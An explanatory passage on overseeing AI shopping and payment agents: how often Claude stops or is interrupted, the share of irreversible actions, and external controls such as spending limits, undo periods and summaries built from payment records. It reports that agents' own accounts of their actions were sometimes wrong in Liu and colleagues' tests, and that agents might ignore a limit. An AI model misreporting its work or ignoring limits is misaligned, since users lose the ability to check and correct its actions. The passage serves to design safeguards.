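About six in ten of Claude's stops therefore concerned what the user wanted or would allow. In a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, so Claude may have failed to ask some questions it should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons itself.

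New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

That approach works for programming because a task has many steps and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works badly for payments. A user can interrupt an agent while it compares shirts, but the payment may take a second, and if she isn't watching she can't stop it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million on its public service were irreversible. About half the actions in that sample were software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions would probably be much higher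 for an agent that mainly shops or trades.

### Limits outside the model

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that agents have more room to misread what a user intends because people oversee them less. Even a well-trained model will sometimes do this, so developers and banks also use controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. They catch different mistakes:

| Control | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
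|---|---|---|
| Limit on each purchase | A £900 coat instead of a £90 one | Ten unwanted £20 orders |
| Limit per week or month | An agent that keeps reordering | The wrong brand, at the usual price |
| Undo period | The wrong shoe size, if she notices in time | A fund that suits her until she needs the cash |
| Summary after the fact | A forgotten subscription | Anything she can't reverse by the time she reads it |

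A spending limit works best if the bank enforces it, because then the agent can't misread or ignore it. How well it protects the user also depends on how often she reviews the purchases. With a limit of £50 a week, the agent could waste £200 before she notices if she checks every four weeks, but £50 if she checks weekly. Signed payment mandates can include narrower limits, such as a product type or an expiry date, and a separate check of the product information can stop a purchase that a spending limit would allow.

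An undo period lets an agent act first and ask afterwards, which is useful when an offer is about to end. For flights booked at least a week before departure, US rules require airlines either to allow cancellation for a full refund within 24 hours or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. An agent could therefore reserve a seat at two in the morning, but it would need to tell the user straight away so that she has time to cancel. It would still need her permission to book, because a right to cancel only limits the damage from an unwanted booking.

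When an agent buys shares, delaying the order is better than letting the user reverse it afterwards. If the agent holds the order overnight, the user can cancel it for free, whereas if it buys immediately and she sells the next morning, she gets whatever the price is by then. The price may rise while the order waits, but for a long-term investment, one night's movement usually matters less than buying the wrong shares.

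Summaries help users notice mistakes that are too small to justify separate alerts, such as an agent gradually switching to more expensive brands. The software should build these summaries from payment records, because an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong, as it was in some of Liu and colleagues' test runs.

A summary should also state what the agent assumed. Suppose the user has authorised the agent to invest up to £500 a month from her £5,000. "Bought £500 of the index fund" will look normal to her. Adding "assuming you won't need this money for five years" gives her a reason to mention the flat while £4,500 is still in savings.
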